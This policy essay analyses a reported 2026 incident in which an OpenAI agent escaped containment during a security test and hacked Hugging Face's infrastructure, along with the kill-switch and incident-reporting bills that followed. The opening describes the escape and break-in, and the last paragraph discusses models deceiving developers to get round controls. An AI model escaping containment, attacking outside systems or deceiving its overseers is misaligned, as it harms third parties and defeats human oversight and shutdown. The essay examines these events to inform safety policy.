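On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had escaped containment during a security test. The agent set off a hack that compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that members of the House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act and the original version of FRONTIER two days after the disclosure.

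The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", when a model does something risky that its developer did not intend. Developers would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). A shutdown order would require such an event in the world, so a jailbreak in a laboratory would not be enough.

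Most adversarial tests leave people arguing about whether the same thing would happen outside the laboratory. In this case, the agent had broken into a real company's systems, so nobody had to infer that it would. There was also less room to argue about the judge, the goals or the realism of the setting. Critics of California's voting-machine tests could say that a real election has poll workers and seals, but here the actual protection, OpenAI's containment, had failed.

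The incident did not show how often such escapes happen. One escape in ten similar tests might justify stopping such tests until OpenAI had rebuilt its containment, while one in 10,000 might call only for repairs. A single escape was still enough evidence for some decisions. Requiring a developer to be able to switch off its own system is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Similarly, the Pentagon needed someone in charge of network defence no matter how often its networks were attacked.

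It is less clear that the proposed rules would have prevented the break-in. A shutdown power helps only if somebody notices the problem in time. On the day the bills were announced, Senator Mark Warner said the break-in was why the country needed secure testing with government agencies involved. He had already proposed that companies submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency before public release. But the break-in happened during a test. A law that requires more tests of dangerous abilities will create more opportunities for such accidents unless it also sets containment standards.

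The incident may have sped up these bills more than it caused them. Warner's proposal came before OpenAI's disclosure, and Congress had been discussing a broader federal draft since June. The published summary of FRONTIER appears to date from 21 July, the day of the disclosure, so most of the work on it must have come earlier. The link is clearer for the AI Kill Switch Act, whose sponsors cited the hack, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

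Even a real break-in did not produce a law quickly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Four months after the July incident, lawmakers were still using it as evidence. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues for SAFE AI partly because models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". The plural makes the problem sound common, but the July incident alone cannot show that it is.

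Governments could learn more from events like this one if developers had to report escapes that hurt nobody. Near misses are probably more common than disasters, so officials could count them without waiting for a catastrophe. The July version of FRONTIER would have helped, because three of its four kinds of reportable incident required no actual harm. One of the three was loss of control, which seems to describe what happened at OpenAI. Under the state laws' narrower definition, a developer might not have to report an escape that caused no injury or loss.

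FRONTIER also made an exception for test results. If a model deceived its developer to get round controls, the deception would count as an incident only if it happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exception makes sense, because developers might stop looking for deception if they had to report every case they provoked as an incident. It also means the regulator would have to get those findings from developers' published risk assessments or from the independent testers.
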